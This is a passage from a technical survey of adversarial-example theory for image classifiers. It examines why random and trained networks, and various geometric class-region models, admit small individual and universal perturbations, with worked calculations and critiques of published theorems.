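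*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves the same √d rule for deeper networks, provided the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The constant in the perturbation size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens quickly as depth increases.

They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary. Each random ReLU layer makes any two inputs more alike. If two inputs are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. After enough layers, the network gives almost the same output for every input, so no perturbation can change the label, but the network is useless as a classifier. Their proof covers only networks with at least d³ layers, or about 29 billion for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't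 apply to networks that people use.

Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output too, with probability at least 95%. The earlier isoperimetric result for these networks gave longer perturbations and no way to find them. Their theorem requires a fixed depth, a width that doesn't increase too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel say this length is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier needs a step of that order.

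All of these theorems hold for any fixed input, so they also hold for most inputs from any distribution, however localised and well separated the inputs are. In the geometric theorems, vulnerability comes from the way the inputs spread through space, and those theorems fail for distributions that are too localised. Daniely and Schacham argue that localised, well-separated inputs are the more relevant case, because people classify the same pictures without being fooled.

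### A direction that all inputs share

Bubeck and colleagues remark, without writing out the proof, that for ReLU the gradient step can be replaced by a step along one direction that does not depend on the input. We can see why by writing ReLU as t/2 + |t|/2, which splits the score into two parts:

f(x) = ½v·x + (a₁|w₁·x| + … + a_h|w_h·x|) / (2√h), where v = (a₁w₁ + … + a_hw_h)/√h.

The vector v has a length of about 1. The first part of the score is linear, so it contributes the same gradient, v/2, at every input. The second part contributes a gradient of about the same length that is nearly perpendicular to v and varies from input to input. Moving a distance t along v therefore changes the score by about t/2, while moving the same distance along the input's own gradient changes it by about 0.71t. To change the score by the same amount, a shared step along v has to be only about √2 times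 as long as a step along the input's own gradient.

Subtracting a suitable multiple of v turns most positive scores negative, and adding it turns most negative scores positive. So v is a universal direction, and one fixed vector flips the sign of the score for nearly all inputs with the same label.

Whether one perturbation works on many inputs depends on the activation. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value |t|, the linear part disappears. Each input still has its own perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, but the gradients at two perpendicular inputs are almost perpendicular, so no single direction works for most inputs. Vulnerability to individual perturbations therefore doesn't imply vulnerability to a shared one, even among random networks that differ only in their activation.

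### The same growth measured per pixel value

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached a similar conclusion for attacks that may change every input value by up to e. Such an attack can change the score by about e times the l1 norm of the gradient, as in the linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the effect to grow in proportion to d, but they did not account for designers using smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs.

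If a single neuron is connected to all d input values and its weights have variance 1/d, their average size is about 0.8/√d and their sizes add up to about 0.8√d. With e = 8/255, the attack can change the neuron's output by 1.4 for CIFAR-10 and by 9.7 for ImageNet. If the input values have a typical size of 1, the output is typically about 1 in size in both cases. The weights would have to shrink like 1/d instead of 1/√d to stop the effect from growing with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth holds at initialisation for most common network designs, almost regardless of how the layers connect.

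This helps explain the last section's finding that averaging blocks of pixels made a classifier more robust. Averaging over 4 by 4 blocks replaces each weight w of the smaller network with 16 weights of w/16, which leaves the l1 norm unchanged. Initialising a network directly at the higher resolution gives it 16 weights of about w/4 in place of each w, which makes the l1 norm about four times as large.

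Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability still grows with dimension after ordinary training and after training on attacked images, but that this growth weakens and eventually vanishes as training penalises large gradients more strongly. Under the √d rule, the change per value needed to fool a network should fall by a factor of 6.25 as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side, but the measured factors for the most robust networks were between 2.4 and 4.7. Training therefore seems to reduce the dependence on dimension without removing it.

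They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve accuracy on new images but severely reduced robustness. Gradient lengths differed greatly between training and test images, so they suggested that a network may behave more like an untrained one away from its training data.

### Does training keep the network fragile?

Training changes the ratio between the score and its gradient, so the results for random weights don't automatically carry over. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28, the square root of the input dimension d = 784, and found that most of 1,000 images had an adversarial perturbation only a few units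 long. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022), which studies attacks confined to a subspace, likewise treats a margin of order 1 as typical of trained networks when inputs have length √d.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves why training doesn't find a robust solution for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that training has reached a network that classifies every training example correctly. As training continues, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of a network that meets the first-order conditions for having the smallest possible weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

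These conditions tie the weights to the data. Suppose there are n training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1. The weight vector of neuron j is then

wⱼ = aⱼ(λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ),

where aⱼ is the neuron's output weight, the λᵢ are never negative, and only inputs that activate the neuron appear in the sum. Each neuron is therefore built out of training inputs.

Now let every training input have length √d, let the dot product of any two be at most p in size, and define

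u = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ.

The dot product of yᵢxᵢ with u is at least d − np, because the input's product with itself contributes d and each of the others can subtract at most p. If np is less than d, this is positive for every i, so wⱼ·u has the same sign as aⱼ. Adding u therefore increases the signal into every neuron that raises the score and decreases the signal into every neuron that lowers it, so it can't lower any input's score. Subtracting u has the opposite effect on each neuron and can't raise any input's score.

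Training can lead directly to universal perturbations because it builds the direction u into all the neurons at once, so the same vector pushes every input towards the same label. An example is the easiest way to see how long the vector must be and whether a more robust network was available.

### A fragile network and a robust one for the same data

Let d = 10,000 and take 100 training inputs of length 100 that are all perpendicular to one another, with 50 in each class. Any two of them are about 141 apart. Network A has only two hidden neurons. Let u₊ be the sum of the positive inputs and u₋ the sum of the negative ones, so that u = u₊ − u₋. The network computes

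f(x) = (max(0, u₊·x) − max(0, u₋·x)) / d,

which gives +1 on every positive input and −1 on every negative one. Subtracting u/n from a positive input halves the first term from 1 to ½ and raises the second from 0 to ½, so the score falls to zero. The length of u is √(nd), or 1,000, so this perturbation has length √(d/n) = 10. Made slightly longer, it changes the label of all 50 positive inputs, and adding it instead changes the label of all 50 negative ones.

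Network B has one hidden neuron for each training input:

f(x) = (2/d) · (sum over i of yᵢ max(0, xᵢ·x − d/2)).

On a training input, the matching neuron receives 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000, while all the others receive −5,000 and stay off. A perturbation of length r can change each of these numbers by at most 100r. If r is less than 50, the matching neuron stays on and the others stay off, so the label cannot change. Network B classifies the same data correctly and withstands perturbations five times as long as the one that makes Network A misclassify.

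Robustness requires much larger weights. When we divide the scale between the layers to minimize the sum of the squares of all the weights and constants, that sum is about 0.28 for Network A and about 200 for Network B. Almost all of Network B's sum comes from the constants −d/2, which keep each neuron off unless the input is close to its own training example. The conditions that the network approaches during training rule out these constants. Under those conditions, a neuron has a small positive constant if only one training input activates it and it supports that input's label.

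The theory applies only when there are few training examples compared with the dimension, at most √d in Montanari and Wu's summary. The condition np < d explains this limit. Random inputs of length √d typically have dot products of about √d, and the largest, p, is a few times greater, so for d = 10,000 the condition holds for only about 30 random inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and their dot products are much larger than those of random vectors of the same length because pixel values are never negative. The comparison between the two networks changes little if each training input becomes a tight cluster of similar ones, so n could count groups instead of single images, but photographs don't form a small number of nearly perpendicular groups either. The proof shows that ordinary training can choose a fragile network when a robust one exists, and that one perturbation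 can then work for a whole class, but it doesn't show that this happens with photographs.

### How much of image space does a network assign to a class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that trained networks are vulnerable because their class regions extend in so many directions that every image lies close to all of them. A class region here is the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9.

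To sample a region, they start from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clip pixel values to between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the samples along their principal components:

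participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

It equals d if all the variances are the same and 1 if only one is above zero. The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically about 3.5% farther away than the first, but in 500 dimensions the difference is only 0.14%. This method underestimates the dimension when it is high, unless the number of samples is enormous.

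On CIFAR-10, the class regions of an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the class regions of an undefended ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results at that resolution, even when Salvatore and colleagues replaced the class description with random letters.

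They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 on average across classes. They also measured how far the gradient search travelled from the noise to the region. The squared distance was close to zero for the regions with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Samples from most regions still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network that classified 71.07% of images correctly under attack, samples for horse, dog and deer resembled the animals, and these regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

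### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and distance by treating a class region as an ellipsoid that extends in q of the d dimensions and has no width in the others. Its centre c and the starting image x are both random points in the unit cube, so each coordinate of x − c has mean zero and variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

In the d − q dimensions where the ellipsoid has no width, x has to move all the way to c, which adds (d − q)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other q dimensions, x is about √(q/6) from the centre. If we replace the ellipsoid with a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of the semi-axes, x only has to cover the part of this distance that lies outside the ball. Together, this gives

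expected squared distance ≈ (d − q)/6 + max(0, √(q/6) − R)².

For d = 3,072 and a very small q, the result is about 512. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes evenly from between 6 and 30, so that its volume roughly matched the estimated volume of the undefended network's regions. They report a squared distance of about 50, but the formula gives only 11, because R is 19.3 and √(3,072/6) is 22.6. Finding the nearest point of the ellipsoid exactly gives about 52, which agrees with the reported value. The formula is too low because the ball of radius R has about 10²⁰⁸ times the volume of the ellipsoid and covers many points beyond the ellipsoid's short axes.

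The larger problem is that even these distances are too long to explain adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of up to about 1.74. The exact squared distance of 52 corresponds to a length of 7.2, more than four times that limit. Yet attacks within this budget fool the undefended network on every image.

The model fits the defended networks no better. One of them has participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and classifies 43.21% of images correctly under attack. If we use these ratios as q, the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width add between 9 and 279 to the squared distance, however wide it is in the others. An attack with a squared length of 3 should then reach almost no images, but more than half end up with a wrong label. Part of the reason is that an attack only has to make another label slightly more likely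 than the correct one, whereas the model gives the distance to a region of high confidence. That region can be far away even when the nearest decision boundary is close.

### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

The participation ratio of 3,060 may reflect the starting noise more than the region. Infinitely many samples of pure noise would have a ratio of exactly d = 3,072. With N samples, the ratio drops to about d/(1 + d/N), which is 3,063 for the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 131,000, and they measured over 130,000. The search stops as soon as it enters the region, so if the region is only a short step away, the finished samples are still almost pure noise.

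This makes the two main findings less independent than they seem. If a network is easy to fool, samples need to move only a short distance from noise, so their participation ratio stays high. Samples must move farther to fool a robust network, and over that distance the gradient can shift them more toward a common pattern, which lowers the ratio. The correlation between dimension and distance would then result largely from the sampling method.

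A low participation ratio also doesn't mean that a region is thin in most directions. Pure noise has a variance of 1/12 in each of 3,072 directions, or 256 in total. Adding a variance of 16.5 in one direction lowers the ratio from 3,072 to about 250, although the samples still vary as widely as noise in all the other directions. Photographs have a low ratio for a similar reason, since a few broad patterns account for most of their variation. The ratio also describes only the photographs that exist, while the images people would accept as a cat include photographs with slight noise added to every pixel.

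The fixed threshold of 0.9 also affects the comparison. Undefended networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks give them only 0.6 to 0.7. For a robust network, the threshold therefore selects unusually strong examples of a class, which may be farther from noise and more similar to each other.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust unless their class regions become lower-dimensional, and note that nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension directly. But training on attacked images could cause both the robustness and the lower dimension, by making every class harder to reach with a short step. To test whether dimension itself matters, researchers would have to reduce the dimension of the class regions without training on attacks, then measure robustness. They would also need a sampler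 that keeps moving after it enters a region, because a search from noise that stops on entry mostly samples the region's edge.

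## What changes when one perturbation must work for many inputs?

Individual vulnerability doesn't imply shared vulnerability, as the random networks with the absolute value as their activation showed. The two claims differ only in the order of their parts:

- Individual: for most inputs x, there is a vector r within the budget that changes the label of x.
- Shared: there is a vector v within the budget that changes the label of x for most inputs x.

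In the individual claim, r may depend on x. In the shared claim, the attacker has to fix v before seeing x.

### A shared vector never does better

If a shared perturbation v changes the label of an input, the attacker could also have chosen v for that input alone. At any budget, the best fooling rate with a shared perturbation is therefore at most the best rate with individual ones. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves this for average losses, which include error rates, and extends it to an attacker who splits a batch into groups and picks one vector for each. Merging two groups never raises the best achievable rate, because the attacker could already have used the same vector for both. Groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on form a series from individual perturbations to a single shared one.

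A single perturbation that works for many inputs can have to be much longer than the perturbations needed for each input separately, as an example with four points in the plane shows. Suppose a classifier labels points "inside" if both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and "outside" otherwise. The points (0.9, 0), (−0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0, −0.9) are each 0.1 from the border, so a separate perturbation of length 0.15 can move each one out. Two vectors within that length are also enough for a fooling rate of 100%, because (0.105, 0.105), which has length 0.148, moves out (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), and its opposite moves out the other two. A single vector applied to all four points must be longer than 1 to move out more than two of them, and longer than √2 to move out all four.

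### The averaging argument

Most proofs that a shared perturbation exists use a counting argument. Suppose that for each of 100 inputs, at least 800 of 1,000 candidate vectors fool the classifier. Then at least 80,000 of the 100,000 input-vector pairs are successes. A vector therefore works on at least 80 inputs on average, so at least one vector must work on 80 or more.

For a random vector v and a random input x, the same step reads

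average over v of P(v fools x, for random x) = average over x of P(v fools x, for random v).

If the right-hand side is at least p, some vector has a fooling rate of at least p. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this argument in both of their theorems on universal perturbations.

The argument requires most of the candidate vectors to work on a typical input, whereas individual vulnerability requires only one. If v is drawn from all directions in d-dimensional space, it is random noise, which must be about √d times as long as a perturbation chosen for the input to cross a flat boundary. A proof that short shared perturbations exist must therefore draw v from a narrower set of directions or use some other property of the boundary.

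The argument also doesn't show that most vectors are good. If one class lies on one side of a flat boundary, a very long random vector is equally likely to point towards the boundary or away from it. The average fooling rate is then close to 50%, but nearly every vector fools either the whole class or none of it. But if the average is 95%, at most one vector in ten can fail on more than half of the inputs.

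### The shared-to-individual ratio

The shared-to-individual ratio measures how much larger the perturbation budget must be when one vector has to work for many inputs. For a given fooling rate, it is the smallest budget at which some single vector reaches that rate, divided by the smallest budget at which perturbations chosen separately for each input reach it. The ratio is never below 1.

For one class on one side of a flat boundary, the ratio is exactly 1. The shortest perturbation that takes an input to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the best direction is the same for every input. A vector of length ξ in that direction moves every input with a margin below ξ across the boundary, and no other vector of that length can move more inputs across. The ratio is most useful within a single class, because a fixed vector can fool at most half of the inputs when two balanced classes lie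 on opposite sides of such a boundary.

### From one input to another in the two-ball model

The two-ball model has a flat boundary, and each class fills a ball of radius 1 whose centre is a short distance from it. Sutton and colleagues ask when a perturbation that works on one input also works on another of the same class. Let x and z be two random inputs from one class, and consider all vectors that push z more than a distance γ past the boundary. By their Theorem 8, the probability that every one of these vectors also changes the label of x is at least

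(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(d/2))²,

where A again limits how unevenly the inputs may fill the ball.

The proof compares only the inputs' distances from the boundary. In high dimensions, x and z almost always both lie within γ/2 of their ball's centre, measured perpendicular to the boundary. So x is at most γ farther from the boundary than z, and any vector that moves z more than γ past the boundary also moves x across it. The table shows the guarantee for d = 3,072 and A = 1, alongside the actual probability, calculated from a normal approximation.

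| Distance γ past the boundary | Guaranteed probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | more than 99.99% |

A perturbation that moves an input z just across the decision boundary also moves another input x across it half the time, because x is equally likely to be closer to the boundary than z or farther from it.

Suppose the centre is 0.05 from the boundary. Pushing a typical z 0.1 past the boundary then takes a vector of length 0.15, three times its margin, but most of that length is a safety allowance for an attacker who has seen only one input. A vector of length 0.08 along the normal fools 95% of the class, and individual perturbations need the same length to fool that share.

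High dimension makes the inputs of a class almost equally far from the boundary, but they share a direction to it only because the model assumes the boundary is flat. Sutton and colleagues also prove a version for uneven boundaries. If the boundary departs from a plane by at most α and has a slope of at most L, a perturbation of length r has to push z an extra 2(Lr + α) past the boundary for a comparable guarantee to hold. For r = 0.2, L = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the extra distance is 0.06.

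### A class that fills a ball

Now suppose the class region itself is a ball of radius 1, with inputs spread evenly through it and a different label everywhere outside. Each input's shortest path out is directly away from the centre, so the input's margin is 1 minus its distance from the centre. In d dimensions, the share of inputs within r of the surface is 1 − (1 − r)ᵈ. With d = 3,072, 95% of inputs are within 0.00098 of the surface.

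For a shared vector v, the inputs that stay inside are those in the overlap between the ball and a copy of it shifted by −v. The overlap is shaped like a lens, and a plane halfway between the two centres cuts it into two equal caps. One of these caps contains the points of the original ball whose component along −v is more than ‖v‖/2. In high dimensions, that component is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d. If v has length t/√d, each cap therefore holds a share 1 − Φ(t/2) of the inputs, and the share that v moves out is

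1 − 2(1 − Φ(t/2)) = 2Φ(t/2) − 1.

For a rate of 95%, t must be 3.92, so the length is 3.92/√3,072, or 0.071. The ratio is about 73. The table gives other rates and the ratio for an ImageNet input.

| Fooling rate | Shared length, d = 3,072 | Individual length, d = 3,072 | Ratio, d = 3,072 | Ratio, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.00023 | 108 | 755 |
| 95% | 0.071 | 0.00098 | 73 | 508 |
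| 99% | 0.093 | 0.0015 | 62 | 434 |

The ratio grows as √d because a fixed vector is almost perpendicular to the outward direction at nearly every input. It moves most inputs sideways, so they leave the ball only because its surface curves. By Pythagoras, a sideways step of length s takes a point near the surface about s²/2 farther from the centre. Moving the point outward by order 1/d therefore takes a sideways step of order 1/√d.

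A ball looks the same from every direction, so all vectors of a given length have the same fooling rate. The attacker needs to know nothing about the classifier or the data except the required length, and the best shared perturbation is no better than random noise of the same length.

### Regions of any shape

Dohmatob and colleagues prove a bound for the ball that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. The lens fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − r²/4), where r is the length of v, so v moves out at least

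1 − exp(−dr²/8)

of the inputs (Theorem 6). For the vector of length 0.071, this guarantees 85%, compared with the actual 95%. They also print a sharper bound for longer vectors, but it gives 96% here, which is more than the true rate. It appears to count one cap of the lens instead of two. Counting both gives a valid guarantee of 92.5%.

Their Theorem 7 extends the result to any closed and bounded region with inputs spread evenly through it. If R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region, some vector of length r or less moves out at least

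1 − exp(−dr²/(32R²))

of the inputs.

The proof combines the averaging argument with the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality. The inequality implies that, among all regions of a given volume, a ball has the largest average overlap with a copy of itself shifted by a random vector of length at most r. On average, a random shift therefore moves at least as large a fraction of inputs out of any other region as out of a ball of the same volume, and some vector must do at least as well as the average.

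Because the theorem uses only the region's volume, it can be very loose. For a cube with sides of length 1 and d = 3,072, R is about 13.4, and the theorem guarantees a 95% rate only for a vector of length 2.4. A vector with equal entries reaches that rate at a length of just 0.054, because an input leaves the cube if any one of its 3,072 coordinates crosses a face. Perturbations chosen separately for each input need a length of only 0.00049, so the ratio of the two lengths is about 111, again of order √d.

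Shape can also bring the ratio close to 1. One example is a slab with two parallel faces a distance w apart that is very long in every other direction. A vector of length 0.95w straight across the slab moves 95% of the inputs out of it, while individual perturbations need only 0.475w because each input can be moved toward the nearer face. The ratio is 2 in any dimension. Theorem 7 guarantees almost nothing here because the slab's large volume makes R large.

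### Can the vector be chosen at random?

Dohmatob and colleagues say that an attacker can choose these perturbations at random, without any information about the classifier. This is true for the ball, but for other shapes their proof bounds only the average rate over random vectors, so it supports the claim only when the guaranteed rate is close to 100%.

The cube and the slab show how much a perturbation's direction can matter. In the cube, a typical random vector needs a length of 0.068 for a 95% rate, only slightly more than the best vector, but a vector that changes a single coordinate needs 0.95. In the slab, random vectors of length w√d/2 move out 39% of the inputs on average, but about one in six moves out fewer than 10%. The best vector moves out far more inputs with a length of only 0.95w, because it points straight at a face.

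### How the result depends on where the inputs lie

Both budgets for the ball are so small because an even spread puts almost every input at its very edge. Suppose instead that the class region still has radius 1, but every input lies at a depth m below its surface, in a random direction from the centre. Individual perturbations need a length of m. A sideways step reaches the surface when (1 − m)² plus its squared length equals 1, so a shared vector needs a length of about √(2m − m²). The ratio is then about

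√((2 − m)/m).

For m = 0.1, the shared length is about 0.44 and the ratio is 4.4, however large d is. A 95% rate requires a slightly greater length, about 0.46 for d = 3,072. The ratio of order √d therefore comes from both the ball's shape and placing the inputs at a depth of order 1/d.

Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the even spread is unnecessary and that a density above some positive level throughout the region would probably be enough. Such a lower limit would preserve some vulnerability, but not necessarily a rate near 100%. For example, if the density is everywhere at least half that of an even spread, a vector that moves out 95% of evenly spread inputs is guaranteed to move out only 47.5%. An upper limit is more useful, because if the density is never more than A times that of an even spread, the share of inputs left inside is at most A times as large as under an even spread.

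For photographs, A would have to be enormous. If a class has localisation exponent λ and the classifier assigns it a sizeable share of the cube, A must be at least roughly e^(λd). Even the ball's stronger bound then gives a positive guarantee only for vectors longer than √(8λ)R. The lowest class average that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured was 0.8, which makes this length 2.5R. That is more than the ball's diameter, so the vector would move every input out of the ball. The exponent would have to be well below 0.5 for the bound to be useful.

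### The ratio in trained networks

Mummadi and colleagues measured both budgets for a network that labels every pixel in photographs of streets. The attacker had to make at least 95% of those labels match the labels of one particular street scene instead. Both budgets are in grey levels per value and are upper limits, because a better attack might have succeeded with less.

| Training | Individual budget | Shared budget | Ratio |
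|---|---|---|---|
| On individually attacked images | 11 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| On images attacked in groups of five | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

The two networks performed about equally well on unaltered images, so training can change the ratio more than threefold with little effect on ordinary performance. Training on shared perturbations made the network harder to fool with shared perturbations but left it easier to fool with individual ones. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an individual perturbation can both add patterns from the target scene and weaken edges already in the picture. A shared perturbation can't weaken edges whose positions vary from image to image, so it has to rely on added patterns, and a network trained on shared perturbations mainly learns to resist the patterns.

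Measured in l2 length, as in the models above, the shared vector that changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels had a length of 2,000 in grey levels, or 4% of an average image's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d times the individual margin at about 20,000 for most images. This implies a margin of about 50, so the shared vector is about 40 times as long as the margin. The DeepFool average of 0.27% of an image's length implies a ratio of only 15. Both ratios are rough and probably too high, because they compare the length of a shared vector that changes 85% of labels with the margin of a typical image.

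Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that if the boundary's orientation near one image were unrelated to its orientation near another, the best shared vector would be about as long as the random noise needed to fool the network. The ratio would then be of order √d, or about 390, but CaffeNet's ratio is at least ten times smaller.

If inputs lie at a depth of 0.27% below the ball's surface, the ball model predicts a shared vector about 7% as long as the input, compared with the measured 4%. But any vector of that length would work in the ball, whereas random vectors as long as the computed one rarely changed CaffeNet's labels. The model therefore predicts roughly the right length but doesn't explain why a shared vector works on CaffeNet, which is vulnerable to particular directions that many images have in common.

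## Which properties of the decision boundary make a shared perturbation possible?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred in 2016, from the success of their shared vectors, that the decision boundaries near different images must have something in common. Later theorems make this precise. The normals near different inputs may lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the gradients at different inputs may align with such a subspace, or the boundary may curve towards many inputs in the same directions. A subspace of dimension m is the set of all linear combinations of m independent vectors, such as a plane through the origin when m is 2.

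Normals or gradients shared across inputs generally give only a universal direction, so the attacker may still have to choose the sign for each input. Shared curvature can give one fixed vector that works whether it is added or subtracted.

### Normals that lie near a common subspace

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use each input's distance to the boundary, its margin, as the unit of length. The smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of x then has length 1 and is the unit normal to the boundary. Their flat model assumes that, near x, the region with x's label lies in a strip between two planes perpendicular to r(x), one margin away on either side. If a vector v has a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, then x + v or x − v gets a new label. The boundary may bend elsewhere, as long as the region stays inside the strip up to the distance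 the attacker uses.

Now suppose that a subspace S of dimension m contains most of every normal, so that the part of r(x) inside S has length at least c for almost all inputs. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that some vector of length at most

√(em) / (δc), with e ≈ 2.718,

is a universal direction for at least 1 − δ of the inputs.

The proof draws v at random from S. A random vector of length ρ in m dimensions typically has a component of about ρ/√m along any given direction, and the chance that the component is smaller than δρ/√(em) is at most δ. So with the length above, v leaves the strip of a typical input with probability at least 1 − δ. By the averaging argument from the last section, at least one v does so for a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs.

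Linear classifiers meet the condition exactly. The normal to the boundary between labels i and j is parallel to wᵢ − wⱼ, the difference of their weight vectors. All these differences lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the number of labels minus one. The table gives the length from the theorem for δ = 0.1 and the length that random vectors from S need to reach an average rate of 90% when each region fills its strip.

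| Labels | m | Theorem's length, in margins | Length random vectors from S need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 521 | 251 |

Random noise from the whole space typically moves an input by one margin along the normal when its length is √d margins, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. The theorem's length is just below this for ten labels on CIFAR-10 and well above it for 1,000 labels on ImageNet. The comparison slightly favors noise, because noise of length √d margins leaves the strip for only about a third of inputs. To reach 90% on ImageNet, noise would need a length of about 3,100 margins, about 12 times the 251 margins needed by vectors from the subspace. But even 251 margins is much longer than the shared vector for CaffeNet, which the last section put at roughly 15 to 40 margins.

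The theorem gives such long vectors because it uses only the number of dimensions, not how the normals are arranged within them. Suppose a linear classifier has ten equally common labels and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and that the highest score on every input exceeds each of the others by g. The difference between two weight vectors has length √2, so the margin is g/√2. Adding slightly more than g times the first label's weight vector, w₁, raises that label's score by more than g and leaves the other scores unchanged. This moves all inputs from the other nine classes to the first label, a fooling rate of 90%, with a vector about 1.4 margins long instead of the theorem's 49.5. On real images, the second-highest score is usually much closer to the highest than the rest are, so a fixed vector has to be longer than 1.4 margins.

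For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the normals lie near a common subspace, but its dimension is typically larger than the number of labels. The guaranteed length is therefore even greater, and they call the flat model only a partial explanation. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, add that the normals of different networks also align, which helps explain why perturbations transfer. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still cites the common subspace as one of the main accounts of universal perturbations, but does not retest it.

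### Gradients that align with a subspace

Checking the condition on normals requires finding the nearest boundary point for every input, which is difficult in a deep network. Dohmatob and colleagues instead use the gradient at the input itself. They consider a two-label classifier with score f and an attacker who wants to make positive scores negative. Let η(x) be the gradient of f at x, rescaled to length 1. A subspace V is viable, with alignment α and failure rate δ, if the part of η(x) that lies in V has length at least α for a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the inputs with positive scores. If V is perpendicular to the gradient at x, a small step within V hardly changes the score.

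A random subspace of dimension k has an alignment of about √(k/d). Dohmatob and colleagues give the example of SimBA, an attack that succeeds on ImageNet more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values. These are about 1% of the values, so the alignment is about 0.1. On a flat boundary, a perturbation limited to them would have to be roughly ten times as long as an unrestricted one. SimBA chooses new changes for every image, so it doesn't produce a universal perturbation.

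An attacker who knows the gradients can choose a much better subspace. Let M be the average of η(x)η(x)ᵀ over the inputs. For any unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is the average squared component of η(x) along u. The eigenvalues of M add up to 1, and the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues span the subspace that contains as much of the gradients as any k dimensions can. If those eigenvalues add up to s, this subspace is viable with any alignment α below √s, and its failure rate is at most

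(1 − s) / (1 − α²).

To see why, let p be the share of inputs whose gradient direction has a part in V shorter than α. The squared length of that part is below α² for these inputs and at most 1 for the others, so its average, s, is at most pα² + (1 − p). Solving for p shows that p is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, at most about 13% of inputs have a part in V shorter than 0.5. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) derives perturbations from leading singular vectors, and this bound explains why such methods can work.

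In the random ReLU network from an earlier section, the gradient is the sum of two parts of about equal length, one that is the same at every input and one that varies. The largest eigenvalue of M is therefore about ½, and nearly every gradient direction has a component of about 0.71 along its eigenvector. But the theorem uses only the average, so at α = 0.5 it guarantees success for just a third of inputs. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, all the eigenvalues are of order 1/d, and no low-dimensional subspace aligns well with the gradients.

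Dohmatob and colleagues call M a covariance matrix, and in one of their two descriptions of the experiments they subtract the average gradient direction before computing M. This is a mistake for universal perturbations, because the average is the part that all inputs share. A linear classifier has the same gradient direction at every input, so subtracting the average leaves a matrix of zeros. The theorem is still true for this matrix, but it no longer guarantees anything.

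### From alignment to a fooling rate

If the gradient were constant, an attacker confined to V could lower the score by at least α‖∇f(x)‖ per unit of distance. The boundary would then be at most m(x)/α away, where m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is the usual estimate of the margin. Dohmatob and colleagues prove two versions of this bound for gradients that vary.

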